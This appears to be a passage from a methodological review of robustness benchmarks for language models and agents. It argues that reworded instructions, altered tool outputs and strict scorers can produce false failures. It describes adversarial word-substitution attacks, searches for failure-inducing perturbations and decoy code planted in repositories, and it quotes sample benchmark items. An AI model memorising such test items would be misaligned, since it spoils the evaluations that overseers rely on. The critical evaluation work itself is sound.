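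Selecting which test items to keep can lower scores sharply even when no item is reworded. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took ordinary test items and removed those that simple classifiers built on a chosen model could answer easily. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the original MNLI items, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. Human annotators had also agreed less about the labels of the remaining items. Models built on the same base as the filtering model usually fell several places in the ranking, which may partly explain BERT's poor result on AdvGLUE.

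Selection also affects the human comparison, because the filters chose items that were hard for models and easy for people. An item stayed in only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its label, so the expected rate at which a single annotator matched the majority label could hardly be below 80%. The actual rate on the curated items was 85% to 92%, depending on the task, which makes the models look very weak by comparison.

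Two results suggest that selection does not fully explain the fragility. ELECTRA did worse than RoBERTa, although the attacks had not targeted ELECTRA. Models also did badly on about a thousand items with irrelevant additions, such as a random web link or the words "and true is true". DeBERTa got only 47% of these right and BERT 24%. Such additions leave the correct answer unchanged, and Wang and colleagues did not filter these items, although the example they print did fool all three models.

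*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, and *aiXamine* (2025) includes 576 AdvGLUE items in a set of safety and security tests. A newer model's score partly reflects whether it shares the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa. Some items are also still unclear. One review begins "This casting travesty transcends our preconceived vision of the holy republic", which a reader could take as either praise or criticism.

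### Later language models

Attack success rates for newer models have some of the same problems. *PivotAttack* (2026) presents a word-substitution attack tested on the language models Qwen and Gemma as well as on older classifiers, and its standard measures still include an automatic similarity score. It also excludes inputs that the language models refused to answer, so the rates cover only the inputs they classified.

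The altered texts have probably improved. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), a language model chose the replacement words, and human evaluators rated the results significantly higher than those of earlier attacks. *PromptRobust* (2023) attacked the instructions given to language models instead of the texts to classify. Five volunteers judged 100 of the altered instructions and found at least 85% acceptable for each type of attack they checked. Since an attack had already selected these instructions, up to 15% of the apparent failures may have been invalid, far less than in most studies of the earlier attacks.

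Scoring can also create false failures, even when the reworded question is valid. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on the same questions with 12 wordings of the instructions. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under a common scoring method that uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. When a judge model instead compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

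Some real variation remained. People checked the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was judged correct. The average can still be stable because some answers improve while others get worse. A tester who counts any change among 12 wordings will therefore report far more instability than one who compares averages.

The same issue arises in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which compares each model's best and worst performance across paraphrases. The gap remained substantial under stricter equivalence checks, which is good evidence that invalid paraphrases do not account for all of it. One of these checks kept a paraphrase only if every judge model rated it equivalent, which raised agreement with human annotators from 92.4% to about 97.7% on a set of school mathematics problems. Invalid paraphrases may still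 account for part of the gap. If 2.3% of paraphrases were invalid and the errors were independent, about 15% of questions would have at least one invalid paraphrase among their seven.

Removing bad items can also make real failures easier to see. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined parts of 15 older benchmarks on which models had seemed close to perfect. They inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong, then corrected errors in the answer key and removed badly written questions. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty items. Someone had created one bad question, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't" to make the original unanswerable.

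Yet on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 answered every question correctly. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Before the cleaning, it was easy to dismiss such errors as label noise.

Faulty items can hide failures as well as create them. The best score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark for agents, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that fails only 19.7% of the tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too strict and reject correct work, while others have tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers judged that checking too little was the main problem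 in 9.4% of all the tasks.

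## Rewording an agent's instructions

OpenAI found faults in tasks as originally written. Rewording a sound task can also introduce faults, because an agent's instructions usually contain several details that each affect the correct outcome. Suppose a shop can pay refunds by bank transfer in two days or to a card in ten. On 8 June a customer writes, "Please refund the blue headphones in order 4417 by 12 June. You should email me a receipt. Don't cancel anything else in the order." Each of the five rewordings below changes one part of the request.

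| Rewording | Effect | Equivalent to the original task? |
|---|---|---|
| "Please refund the blue headphones in order 4417." | The slower card refund becomes acceptable | No |
| "You may email me a receipt." | The agent can leave out the email | No |
| "Try not to cancel anything else in the order." | The agent can cancel other items if it sees no other way | No |
| "Please refund the headphones in order 4417 by 12 June." | If the order contains two pairs, the agent has to ask which one | Only if there is one pair, or the customer can answer |
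| "Could you refund the blue headphones in order 4417 by 12 June?" | None | Yes |

Dropping the deadline, making the receipt optional or softening the prohibition loosens the request. An agent that does everything the original asked for would still pass, so these versions cause false failures only when an agent does something the new wording allows but the original didn't, such as choosing the card refund. Changing "blue" to "black" would cause more false failures, because every agent that followed the new request would fail.

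Weakening a prohibition often doesn't change the final database. It does matter if, say, the shop's software can refund the headphones only by cancelling the whole order. The agent must then stop and tell the customer under the original request, but may cancel the order under the weaker version. Frias's audit showed that automatic checks are poor at catching such edits.

Removing a single rule from an agent's instructions can lower its score. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents a project plan and then asked for its steps one at a time, sometimes mentioning a finished step again. A large Qwen3 model got 38% of the projects entirely right when the plan said that each step is performed only once, and 27% when the plan left that sentence out. The scorer apparently required the same behaviour both times, so some of the extra failures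 were probably violations of a rule the agent had never received.

### How current tests check their rewordings

Recent agent tests vary widely in how carefully they check altered requests. Rabanser and colleagues reword requests in ways that should keep the same outcome, as do Gupta, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), and *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026). Two other benchmarks, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), make requests worse, for example by removing a detail or adding a contradiction.

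| Test | What produced the changes | Automatic check | Human check of the items | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | GPT-4o, five versions per task | At least 10 characters long | None described | Varied substantially between models |
| Gupta | Set types of edit, with a language model for paraphrases | None described | None described | From 96.9% to 88.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, with GPT-4o mini for typing errors | Judge model, on a sample of 196 pairs | None described | Under 5 points |
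| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Judge model | Three annotators, 328 pairs | 21% to 52% of the original score |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Verifier model and software checks | None described | 21.8% and 26.4% of the original score, on two benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | A language model with instructions tuned to cause failures | A solvability condition | None described | About 7 points on τ²-Bench, from altered requests |

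Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to imitate how people really type and to preserve all the original information. Software then removed stray formatting and discarded any version shorter than ten characters, which does nothing to check the meaning. Their score for robustness to rewording is

R = min(A′ / A, 1),

where A is the agent's accuracy on the original tasks and A′ its accuracy on the reworded ones. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the original tasks and valid rewordings never affect it. If 4% of the rewordings are invalid and it fails 90% of those, it completes 77.2% of the reworded tasks, so R is 0.965 instead of 1. The averaging keeps this error fairly small, but it is large enough to reorder agents that score close together.

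The examples that Rabanser and colleagues print include changes of this kind. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. It also refers to "recent" rather than the most recent census data. Such a version is easier than the original, and success on it can offset a real failure elsewhere when results are averaged.

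In another example, a passenger's "3 checked bags" become "a few bags with me", three in total. The agent now has to ask whether the passenger wants to check them. If the simulated customer's script is the reworded text, it doesn't contain the answer. This example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, but the same model wrote the rewordings in both settings.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope well with technical faults but struggle with rephrased requests. Invalid rephrasings may be part of the explanation. Software generated the faults and format changes by fixed rules, but a language model wrote the rephrased requests, and the paper doesn't mention anyone checking them. The researchers did screen the original tasks, using only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.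 Removing the flawed tasks improved accuracy but did not consistently improve robustness.

Gupta's result rests on only 20 tasks, which the agents attempted eight times each at each level of rewording. The two percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs each with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now outdated. If every attempt at a task used the same text, two invalid rewordings could cause all 14 extra failures. The stronger level also included corrections partway through a task, which can change the task if they arrive after the agent has acted.

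### A judge finds no broken items

Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on 199 short tasks that each require the right tool call. They added typing errors to the request, paraphrased it, or paraphrased the descriptions of the tools or their parameters. They used GPT-4o mini to write the typing errors because stronger models tended to correct them silently or refuse to make them.

A judge model, GPT-5.4, then rated about 50 pairs of each type from 1 (intent broken) to 5 (identical). The averages ranged from 4.72 to 5.00, and no pair scored 1 or 2. However, four pairs scored 3, which means that a parameter or constraint had become ambiguous. Three of them were among the 46 paraphrased parameter descriptions, including one that changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure", a different quantity. The audit's headline figure leaves these four pairs out because it counts only scores of 1 and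 2. The samples are also small, so finding no broken pairs among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The median model lost only 2.4 points across these four types of change, and the margin of error for each model was about 7 points. Even this small loss may not reflect fragility, because some of the altered tasks may be invalid. If 4% of them were invalid and a model failed 90% of those, a model that gets 65% of the original tasks right would lose about 2 points. So the study shows that current models cope well with such changes, but not how much of the loss is due to fragility.

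### Requests with missing or contradictory details

Xu and colleagues remove, add or falsify information in one of four places, such as the user's request, without trying to keep the request equivalent. When they remove a detail that the agent needs, they also change the scoring to require the agent to ask for it, and the simulated user then supplies it. This keeps the task solvable, so an agent that guesses instead of asking has made a real mistake.

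It is harder to score an agent fairly when a request contains false information, because an agent that follows the request exactly is at fault only if it could have found out that the request was wrong. In *AgentPerturb*, a verifier model checks that the original goal is unchanged and that at least one way of reaching it remains, and it rejects any item that fails.

The results give a rough check on whether the changed tasks can still be solved. No agent can complete an impossible task, so the smallest loss among the models sets an upper limit on the share of solvable tasks that the changes made impossible. On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% of its score while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6% on the same tasks. Impossible tasks can therefore explain only a small part of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's loss. The limit is looser on the other benchmark, Toolathlon,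 where the least affected model lost 11.6%. This check also misses tasks whose correct answer has changed, since an agent can pass those by overlooking the change.

*AgentNoiseBench* repeats the design of the old text attacks more closely. Wang and colleagues adjusted a text generator's instructions to lower a strong reference agent's success as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. Such a search also favors changes that make the task impossible, if the solvability check misses them. It seems to have found few of these, since altered requests lowered the success of OpenAI's o3, the paper's example of a reference agent, only from 70% to 68% on τ²-Bench.

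Among the changes to requests, contradictions did the most damage, and they are also the hardest to score. If a customer asks for a flight on the 27th and later for one on the 28th, an agent that books the 28th behaves sensibly, but a verifier that still checks for the 27th will count this as a failure.

### A test with human checks

Kim and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds household objects and moves them around. They reworded each of 226 instructions in 29 ways, varying the verb phrase and the object names separately. Before any agent had attempted the reworded instructions, three annotators compared 328 of them with the originals. The annotation guidelines did not indicate which answer would favour the benchmark. The annotators disagreed on 39 pairs. After reviewing these, the researchers concluded that the rewording preserved the task in 319 of the 328 pairs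 (97.3%).

The nine rejected pairs all involved substituted words, such as "wipe" for "cloth" and "cackleberry" for "egg". Kim and colleagues kept such pairs in the benchmark as a test of rare synonyms. Object synonyms appear in 10 of the 29 types, or about 113 of the sampled pairs. If all nine rejected pairs belong to this group, as the printed examples do, about 8% of the group is invalid, compared with 2.7% of the whole sample.

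The 39 disputed pairs are far too few to explain the results. One small model, trained on the game with GiGPO, succeeded 89.2% of the time when the instruction kept the original object names and 12.1% when it used synonyms. Even if all 39 pairs were invalid object synonyms, they would make up only about a third of the synonym group. Such small models could usually match the synonym to the right object when shown the full list of names, but during the game they often saw the object and failed to pick it up. When an added program replaced the synonym with the closest name seen so far, the model's success on the synonym group rose to 57.6%, so most of those instructions must be solvable.

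Another group of rewordings is less certain to preserve meaning than you would think from the human ratings. The benchmark rewords "put a book in sidetable" as "is the book in the sidetable yet?" and as a remark that the side table is missing a book. In a game whose only purpose is moving objects, people will read both as requests. But a customer who asks "Is my flight on the 27th yet?" has not authorized the agent to change the booking, so the agent should answer the question. Among the changes to the verb phrase, such questions and hints caused the largest typical losses. A similar loss in a booking test would not show that the agent is fragile.

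### Why rewording changed more answers than formatting did

In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared the effects of paraphrases and synonyms with those of reordered sentences, new formatting and irrelevant additions. Ten language models worked step by step through school mathematics, competition mathematics and questions that require several documents. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the models' answers 19.69 percentage points more often than the other changes did. An answer counted as changed if it differed from the model's answer to the original question, whether or not the original answer was correct.

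Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and the slightly larger Qwen2.5-7B judged whether the correct answer had stayed the same. Fixed rules made the other changes, and a program confirmed that numbers, units and question words were still present. The group that changed more answers is therefore more likely to include questions whose meaning changed. For example, "Ana had 12 sweets and shared them equally with Ben" leaves Ana with six sweets, but replacing "shared them equally with" with "gave them to" leaves her with none.

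Suppose models change their answer on 90% of altered questions and 20% of unaltered ones, and only the paraphrases and synonyms contain altered questions. Then 28% of the paraphrases and synonyms would have to be altered to produce the full 19.69-point gap. If 10% were altered, they would produce about 7 points of it.

As their main control, Zhang and Guo compared changes of equal size, matching the two groups by number of characters edited, shared words, embedding similarity and length. The gap stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points, so it can't be explained by paraphrases changing more text. Altered questions could still explain it, because a small edit can change the correct answer as easily as a large one.

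Differences between models are more informative. An altered question should change the answer of any capable model, so altered questions should produce a gap in all of them. The gap was 11.10 points without the Qwen models, which, together with the overall average, implies a gap of roughly 40 points for the Qwen models. Altered questions that affect all models alike can't explain that difference. On Qwen2.5-14B, which Zhang and Guo held back for a separate test, the gap was only about 1 point. If its rewordings were of the same quality, few of them can have been altered, unless reordering and the other rule-based changes spoiled about as many questions. But a gap of 1 point also counts against the claim that agents in general are more sensitive to rewording than to formatting.

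Several other results in the paper make the size of the gap uncertain:

- When other models wrote the changes, the pattern of gaps was similar for two Qwen writers (a correlation of 0.79) but much less so for a Qwen writer and one from another family (0.34). This comparison covered only eight combinations of model and task.
- A second judge model agreed only moderately with the first on a sample of 1,486 decisions, with a kappa of 0.50. These were apparently decisions about whether two answers matched. With the second judge, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 combinations, close to what chance would give.
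- The headline analysis found a positive gap in 64 of 68 combinations. A separate analysis of 28 original combinations found one in only 14, which is hard to reconcile with the first count if both used the same runs.

Zhang and Guo suggest that future work have people label whether the rewordings are equivalent. Without those labels, the study is moderate evidence that, for some models, rewording changes answers more often than formatting does, and weak evidence that the typical difference is 20 points.

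### When the scorer expects the original words

A test may report a failure even when the rewording is valid and the agent acts correctly, because the scorer checks for the original words. Suppose the rewording changes "New York" to "NYC" in a request for a flight. The agent calls the search tool with "NYC", but the answer key contains "New York". In a full simulation, the tool might accept both names, or return an error that lets the agent try again. A scorer that compares a single call with the answer key marks the call wrong.

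Many tests of tool use score this way. *UniACE* (2026) includes a grading prompt modelled on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. The grader accepts calls in any order but gives zero if any parameter value differs from the expected one.

Such mismatches may have contributed to the losses that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025). They rephrased requests from the Berkeley benchmark and also changed the set of available tools. According to Zhou and colleagues, performance fell by 13% to 19%, and many of the errors were mismatched parameter values. A mismatch can mean that the agent misread the date or the city, or that it used an equivalent name that the answer key did not list. Someone has to read the failed calls to distinguish the two, because the percentage combines them.

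Zhou and colleagues drew some of their tasks from the same benchmark and found much smaller losses. One likely reason is that they told the paraphrasing model not to change any locations, names, numbers or dates in a request. The values that the scorer compares then stay the same, and the agent can copy them. This avoids many false failures but makes the test easier, since real users do use abbreviations such as "NYC".

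This protection failed in one of their items with typing errors, where a doctor's name became "Dr. Smmith" even though the instructions for adding errors also ruled out changes to proper names. The scorer for that task ignores capitalization but otherwise requires an exact match. If it still expects the correct spelling, an agent that copies the name as the user typed it fails, while one that corrects it passes. The right behaviour depends on the task. Correcting an obvious slip may help when looking up an appointment, but it could be wrong when registering a new patient.

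The software that reads an agent's output can also cause false failures. Zhou and colleagues wrote a parser that accepts many ways of formatting a tool call, some of them specific to one model. If none of the patterns fits, the software records that the agent made no call. A rewording that led a model to make a correct call in a format the parser doesn't recognize could look like a failure to act.

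Even researchers looking for fragility in agents can mistake a scoring fault for it. Zhou and colleagues cited a published bug report or study for each type of change. They first cited one report as evidence that paraphrasing a tool's description leads agents to choose the wrong tool. When they reread the report, they found that it described a scorer bug and missing documentation, so they replaced it.

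### Are modern paraphrasers good enough?

The evidence largely supports the view that these problems are specific to the old word-substitution attacks. Those attacks took words from a thesaurus or a list of nearest vectors, whereas a modern language model reads the whole request and can follow an instruction to keep every detail. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted only 24% of TextFooler's single substitutions, while Kim and colleagues judged 97.3% of whole reworded instructions to be equivalent. Most of the newer tests also don't search for a rewording that makes the agent fail, and such searching was the main reason bad items accumulated among the old attacks' successes.

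The reply is strongest when the measured loss is large. An invalid share of 2.7% can't explain why the agents in Kim and colleagues' study lost between a fifth and a half of their success. The reply is much weaker for agents that rarely fail. If an agent failed on only 2% of valid rewordings, the same 2.7% could account for more than half of its failures. As agents improve, the share of invalid rewordings has to fall too, or they could account for a growing proportion of the failures.

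The 97.3% figure may also be too high for other tasks. An ALFWorld instruction contains little more than an action and two objects, and the writing model reworded the action and the objects separately. A refund request can contain an item, an amount, a deadline, a payment method and a prohibition, and the company's policy adds more rules. If a paraphraser had a 0.5% chance of damaging each detail, independently of the others, it would damage 1.5% of instructions with three details and 4.9% of those with ten.

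Searching for rewordings that cause failures can still select ones that change the meaning, however good the writer is. Human annotators rejected many of the reworded exam questions that Liang and colleagues' search had selected and their automatic checker had accepted. *AgentNoiseBench* also optimizes for failure, but o3's performance dropped only slightly, which suggests that few of the benchmark's items were impossible.

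## Changing tool outputs while keeping the task solvable

In *AgentNoiseBench*, altered requests barely affected o3's success rate on τ²-Bench, but altered tool outputs lowered it from 70% to 57%. Across all the models Wang and colleagues tested, altered tool outputs lowered success on that benchmark by an average of about 22 points, three times as much as altered requests did. They argue that a model can often use its knowledge of language to repair a flawed request, whereas tool outputs are its only objective evidence about the current state of the task.

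It is harder to build a fair test by changing tool outputs than by changing instructions. An instruction sets the goal, but a tool output is evidence about the world, so a small edit to it can change which action is right. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest flight after 11:00, and the search returns one at 18:00 for $150 and one at 19:00 for $170. If a tester changes $150 to $190 in the search result, a sensible agent will book the 19:00 flight. The verifier still accepts only the 18:00 flight, because the tester didn't change the database behind the search. If the tester also changes the fare in the database, the 19:00 flight becomes the right answer, and the answer key has to change too.

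### What each change must leave alone

Testers change tool outputs in several ways, and each way puts something different at risk. The examples here all concern a flight search.

| Change | Example | What must stay fixed | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Dates in a different style | Every value the agent needs, with only one possible reading | "05/06/2024" could mean 5 June or 6 May |
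| Renamed tool | "find_trips" for "search_direct_flight" | What the tool does, and enough information to choose it | The description never mentions that the flights are direct |
| Added noise | Log numbers and timestamps | The original facts, with nothing that contradicts them | The noise includes a second departure time |
| Misleading or outdated content | Yesterday's fares | The true state of the world, and a way to discover it | No other tool shows today's fares |
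| Temporary fault | The first search times out | A later call works, and the agent has time to make it | The test ends before the agent can retry |
| Permanent fault | The search never works | Another way to finish, or credit for reporting the problem | The verifier still requires a booking |

### Changes that are equivalent by construction

For some changes, the method guarantees that the correct outcome stays the same. For example, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* renames tools and uses software to translate the new names back. The new names are synonyms in one version of the test and meaningless symbols in another. Both versions keep a detailed description of what each tool does.

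On WebShop, a simulated online shop, AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 with the original tool names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. It had been trained on recorded runs from the same benchmark. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5. Both models are now old, but GPT-3.5's scores show that the renamed tasks were solvable, so AgentLM-14b's drop was a real failure. Some of the trained agents kept calling tools by their old names.

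The guarantee covers what the tools do, but not how easily an agent can work that out. In TextCraft, another of the 16 environments, both trained and untrained agents scored substantially lower, perhaps because the original names had carried useful information. The method also leaves the environment's messages unchanged, so a message that mentioned a tool by its old name would mislead the agent.

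When an agent repairs software, a tester can also secure equivalence by rewriting the source files the agent reads through its tools without changing what the program does. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of 14 such rewrites in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, including swapping the two branches of an if-statement and renaming a local variable. They call two versions of a project equivalent if, for every possible input, both return the same value or raise the same error and have the same visible effects. If each rewrite preserves behaviour in this sense, any combination of them does too.

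The difficult part is making sure that every rewrite is safe. For example, changing a + b to b + a is harmless if a and b are numbers, but not if they are pieces of text. One altered project can contain thousands of rewrites, so even a rare mistake is likely to occur somewhere. Mahmud and colleagues therefore applied each rewrite wherever it fitted in three projects with about 43,000 tests, and every test gave the same result as before. Before giving an agent an altered project, they also checked that the task's own tests gave the same results as on the original. They describe these checks as "evidence rather than proof", because tests exercise only part of a program's behaviour.

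They then ran four models, each in two agent programs, on 54 repair tasks from two benchmarks. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations. They chose the rewrites at random instead of searching for harmful ones, and repeated the runs to separate the effect from chance. A drop of a few points in this study is therefore better evidence of fragility than a much larger drop in a test without these checks.

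Even so, a program that behaves the same can be harder to work on. Two of the rewrites plant decoys, such as an unused method named after a term in the bug report, so an agent that searches for the term also finds irrelevant code. The correct repair still works, but few real projects contain such decoys, so failures caused by them are weak evidence about how agents perform in ordinary use. Agents sometimes noticed the tampering. When Mahmud and colleagues did not limit the number of files with decoys, agents often restored the original project with a version-control command, so the researchers capped the number at ten files per pass.

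### Solvability as a condition in a search

When Wang and colleagues search for the most damaging instructions θ for their text generator G, solvability is a formal condition:

maximize L(G(x; θ)) subject to I(G(x; θ)) = 1,

where x is the original text, L is the reference agent's loss of success, and I is 1 if the task remains solvable and 0 if not. They do not explain how they compute I, or report that people checked it, so the search may have kept some impossible tasks.

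Their printed examples show how different the risks are. In one, a customer with an economy booking from Chicago to Philadelphia asks how many suitcases the reservation allows, and the original tool output gives the allowance as one.

- With redundant information, the output gains timestamps and log numbers but still gives one bag.
- With an incomplete response, the output loses the cabin class but still gives one bag.
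- With a misleading signal, the output still gives one bag, and adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra baggage free.
- With an execution failure, the output is only an error message, so the agent needs a later call to work.
- With an erroneous output, the reservation is in first class with three bags.

If the tool returns the incorrect record every time and nothing else contradicts it, an agent that answers "three" has used its evidence correctly and could reach the expected answer only by guessing. The task is solvable if a second call returns the true record or another source reveals the mistake, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether either is the case. They write that altered outputs do so much damage because agents cannot work out the state of the environment once the objective facts are missing or corrupted. If that were strictly true of a task, the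 task would be unsolvable.

As with *AgentPerturb*, the least affected model's results give a rough check on solvability. When tool outputs were incomplete, GPT-4.1's score on in-store service tasks from another benchmark, VitaBench, fell from 59% to 13%, while o3's fell only from 64% to 62%. Nearly all the tasks that o3 could do therefore remained solvable, and GPT-4.1's failures were probably mostly on tasks that could still be solved.

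The results for erroneous outputs are less reassuring. On retail tasks, all 16 models in the detailed results lost between 21 and 28 points, and each lost at least 29% of its successes. We would expect this pattern if the false outputs had made the same tasks impossible for every model, but a weakness shared by all of them would produce a similar one. On airline tasks, no model lost more than 3 points, so the false facts there may seldom have affected the outcome.

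This check has limits in question answering, where a model can succeed without evidence if it remembers the answer from training. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.25 with the original search outputs and 0.29 when Wang and colleagues injected execution failures. Some of the detailed figures are also doubtful. On the in-store tasks, each of the 16 models has exactly the same score with redundant outputs as with the original ones, which is very unlikely if the researchers ran the two conditions separately.

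### When a rival tool looks cheaper or faster

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues changed the information agents see about tools' cost or speed, and accuracy fell by about 40 points on average. In four of the six versions, they gave the agent a near-copy of the correct tool and added a sentence to the request, such as "Use the cheapest available tool if possible." They still counted only the original tool as correct, which would be wrong if the copy really were cheaper.

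Zhou and colleagues argue that the copy only sounds cheaper. Its name may end in "_Budget", but its description lists a higher cost, so an agent that read the descriptions would choose the original. They call the mistake of choosing the copy "name bias". Their results give this explanation some support. In the cost versions, 18 of the 21 models did better when the copy's name was meant to end in a neutral "_1" than when it was meant to suggest a saving.

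However, their summary of the changes places the misleading description on the correct tool instead of the copy. If that description makes the correct tool look more expensive, choosing the copy is reasonable. The printed examples don't show which tool has the misleading description, because they give the tools' names without their descriptions. The audit by a judge model doesn't clarify this either, since it covered only typing errors and paraphrases.

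The two versions with abbreviated names are harder to defend. In one example, the request is "What is the capital of Brazil?" and the correct tool is "country_info.capital". Zhou and colleagues added a tool called "cou_info.cap" and made it the only correct choice. The model called the original tool, which was still available and would presumably have returned the capital, but the scorer marked the call wrong. Zhou and colleagues again attribute the error to name bias, because the model could have identified the new tool only from its description. But the model had no reason to reject the original, because the request doesn't mention cost or speed.

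These two versions make up about 41% of the altered cases and caused the largest losses. Without them, the average loss falls from 40 points to 30 for MUA-RL-8B, one of the models tested, and from 33 to 20 for ToolRL-DR-Full, which Zhou and colleagues had trained on changes of this kind.

The remaining losses are also approximate, because the original accuracy comes from 199 tasks, and 51 of these belong to a source that the cost and speed changes don't cover. If those 51 tasks are easier or harder than the rest, part of the difference in accuracy comes from leaving them out rather than from the changes.

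### Errors that call for something other than a retry

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the result of each agent's first tool call with an error message, then scored the agent's next turn. To pass, the agent had to call the correct tool again, which is a fair requirement after a timeout. One agent responded to a timeout by asking the customer to repeat an account token, although nothing suggested that the token was wrong.

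They required the same retry after an error message that the credentials were "invalid or expired". Repeating the call with the old token would be pointless, so it would be sensible to ask the customer for a new one. Another error message is for too many requests in the past minute, after which the agent should wait before retrying.

OpenAI's o4-mini got 71% of the original tasks right. It scored between 52% and 67% after a timeout, a server error, a malformed reply or a reply with unexpected fields, but 10% or less after rejected credentials or a rate limit. The last two errors account for about three quarters of its total loss, and without them its average loss would be 10 points instead of 28. Some of its failures may still have been unreasonable, but the score does not distinguish giving up from asking for valid credentials.

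Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when a timeout recurs on up to three calls. A small model trained to use tools recovered 47.7% of the time after a single timeout and 14.6% when it recurred. The agent can't tell whether the next call will work, so at some point it should stop and report the problem. If a test gives no credit for such a report, its designers need to tell the agent how often to retry.

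### Outdated documents and false descriptions

*AgentPerturb* (Xu et al.) describes a customer service agent that follows an outdated policy document and approves a refund that the current rules prohibit. Whether the agent is at fault depends on what else it can see. If the document carries an old date, or the agent can look up the current policy, the agent should have checked. But if the outdated document is the only policy available and nothing marks it as old, approving the refund is the right decision given what the agent can see. A verifier that requires a refusal would then penalize the agent for following its instructions.

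The verifier model checks that a successful path remains, but the agent may have no reason to take it. Even if the agent cannot learn that the policy has changed, a successful path exists because the agent could reach the expected outcome by refusing the refund at random.

Some of their changes to tools raise the same difficulty. They may list a function under a false name while the software accepts only the real one. An agent that uses the false name gets an error and can try others, but a false description of what a tool does causes no error. Rewriting a description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, and Xu and colleagues point out that the agent gets no signal that it has misunderstood. Some of those failures may therefore have been unavoidable. In their audit of 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model rarely questioned the altered information, but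 this is a fault only where the model had reason to doubt that information.

A test that removes information is easier to keep fair, because the agent can ask for what is missing. In one task about a company acquisition, the altered notes omit the buyer's own valuation multiple, which is needed for the calculation, but the correct answer is still $5,871.6 million.

The most direct evidence that an altered task is solvable is that people can solve it. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 149 tasks across ten websites, both in their original form and with six kinds of change, including distorted layouts, pop-up windows, and buttons that needed a double click. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven versions. When actions failed at random 35% of the time, the students needed 10.3 steps on average instead of 7. That is close to the 7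 / 0.65, or about 10.8, steps expected if they simply repeated each failed action, so the faults seem to have been temporary.

The agents did much worse. The best model overall, o4-mini, passed 61% of the checkpoints on the original sites and 34% when buttons needed a double click that the site did not mention. Given the human results, it is unlikely that scores dropped because the tasks became impossible. However, Bai and colleagues stopped each agent after 100 steps, and the models averaged between 82 and 98 steps in that version. Many agents probably reached the limit, so some might have found the new rule with more steps.

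### Many altered outputs in one task

An agent may read many altered outputs during a task, and a single bad one can make the task impossible. If each altered output is safe with probability 0.98, and the outputs are independent, the chance that all 20 outputs in a trajectory are safe is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Hauser and colleagues used the same multiplication for texts with several substituted words. By this calculation, a method that makes 2% of outputs unsafe would leave at least one unsafe output in about a third of the tasks. To reduce this to 5% of tasks, the tester would need to limit unsafe outputs to about one in 390.

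The share of invalid tasks may be lower than a third, because not every unsafe output affects the result. A false fare does not matter if the customer would not have taken that flight at any price. Unsafe outputs may also cluster in a few tasks, for instance because the method damages the outputs of one tool.

An agent that makes more calls also tends to receive more altered outputs. Under the same assumptions, the chance of receiving only safe outputs falls from 82% for an agent that makes 10 calls to 55% for one that makes 30. A careful agent that looks up more information could therefore face more invalid tasks than a hasty one, unless the extra lookups help it spot false outputs. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their single-error tests by altering only the first call.

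Wang and colleagues found that changing tool outputs in the middle of a task hurt most models' performance more than changing them at the beginning or end. They suggest that agents at this stage treat new information as reliable because it adds to what they have already gathered. Another possibility is that the middle is when agents look up the facts that determine the answer, so changes then are more likely to make the expected answer wrong.

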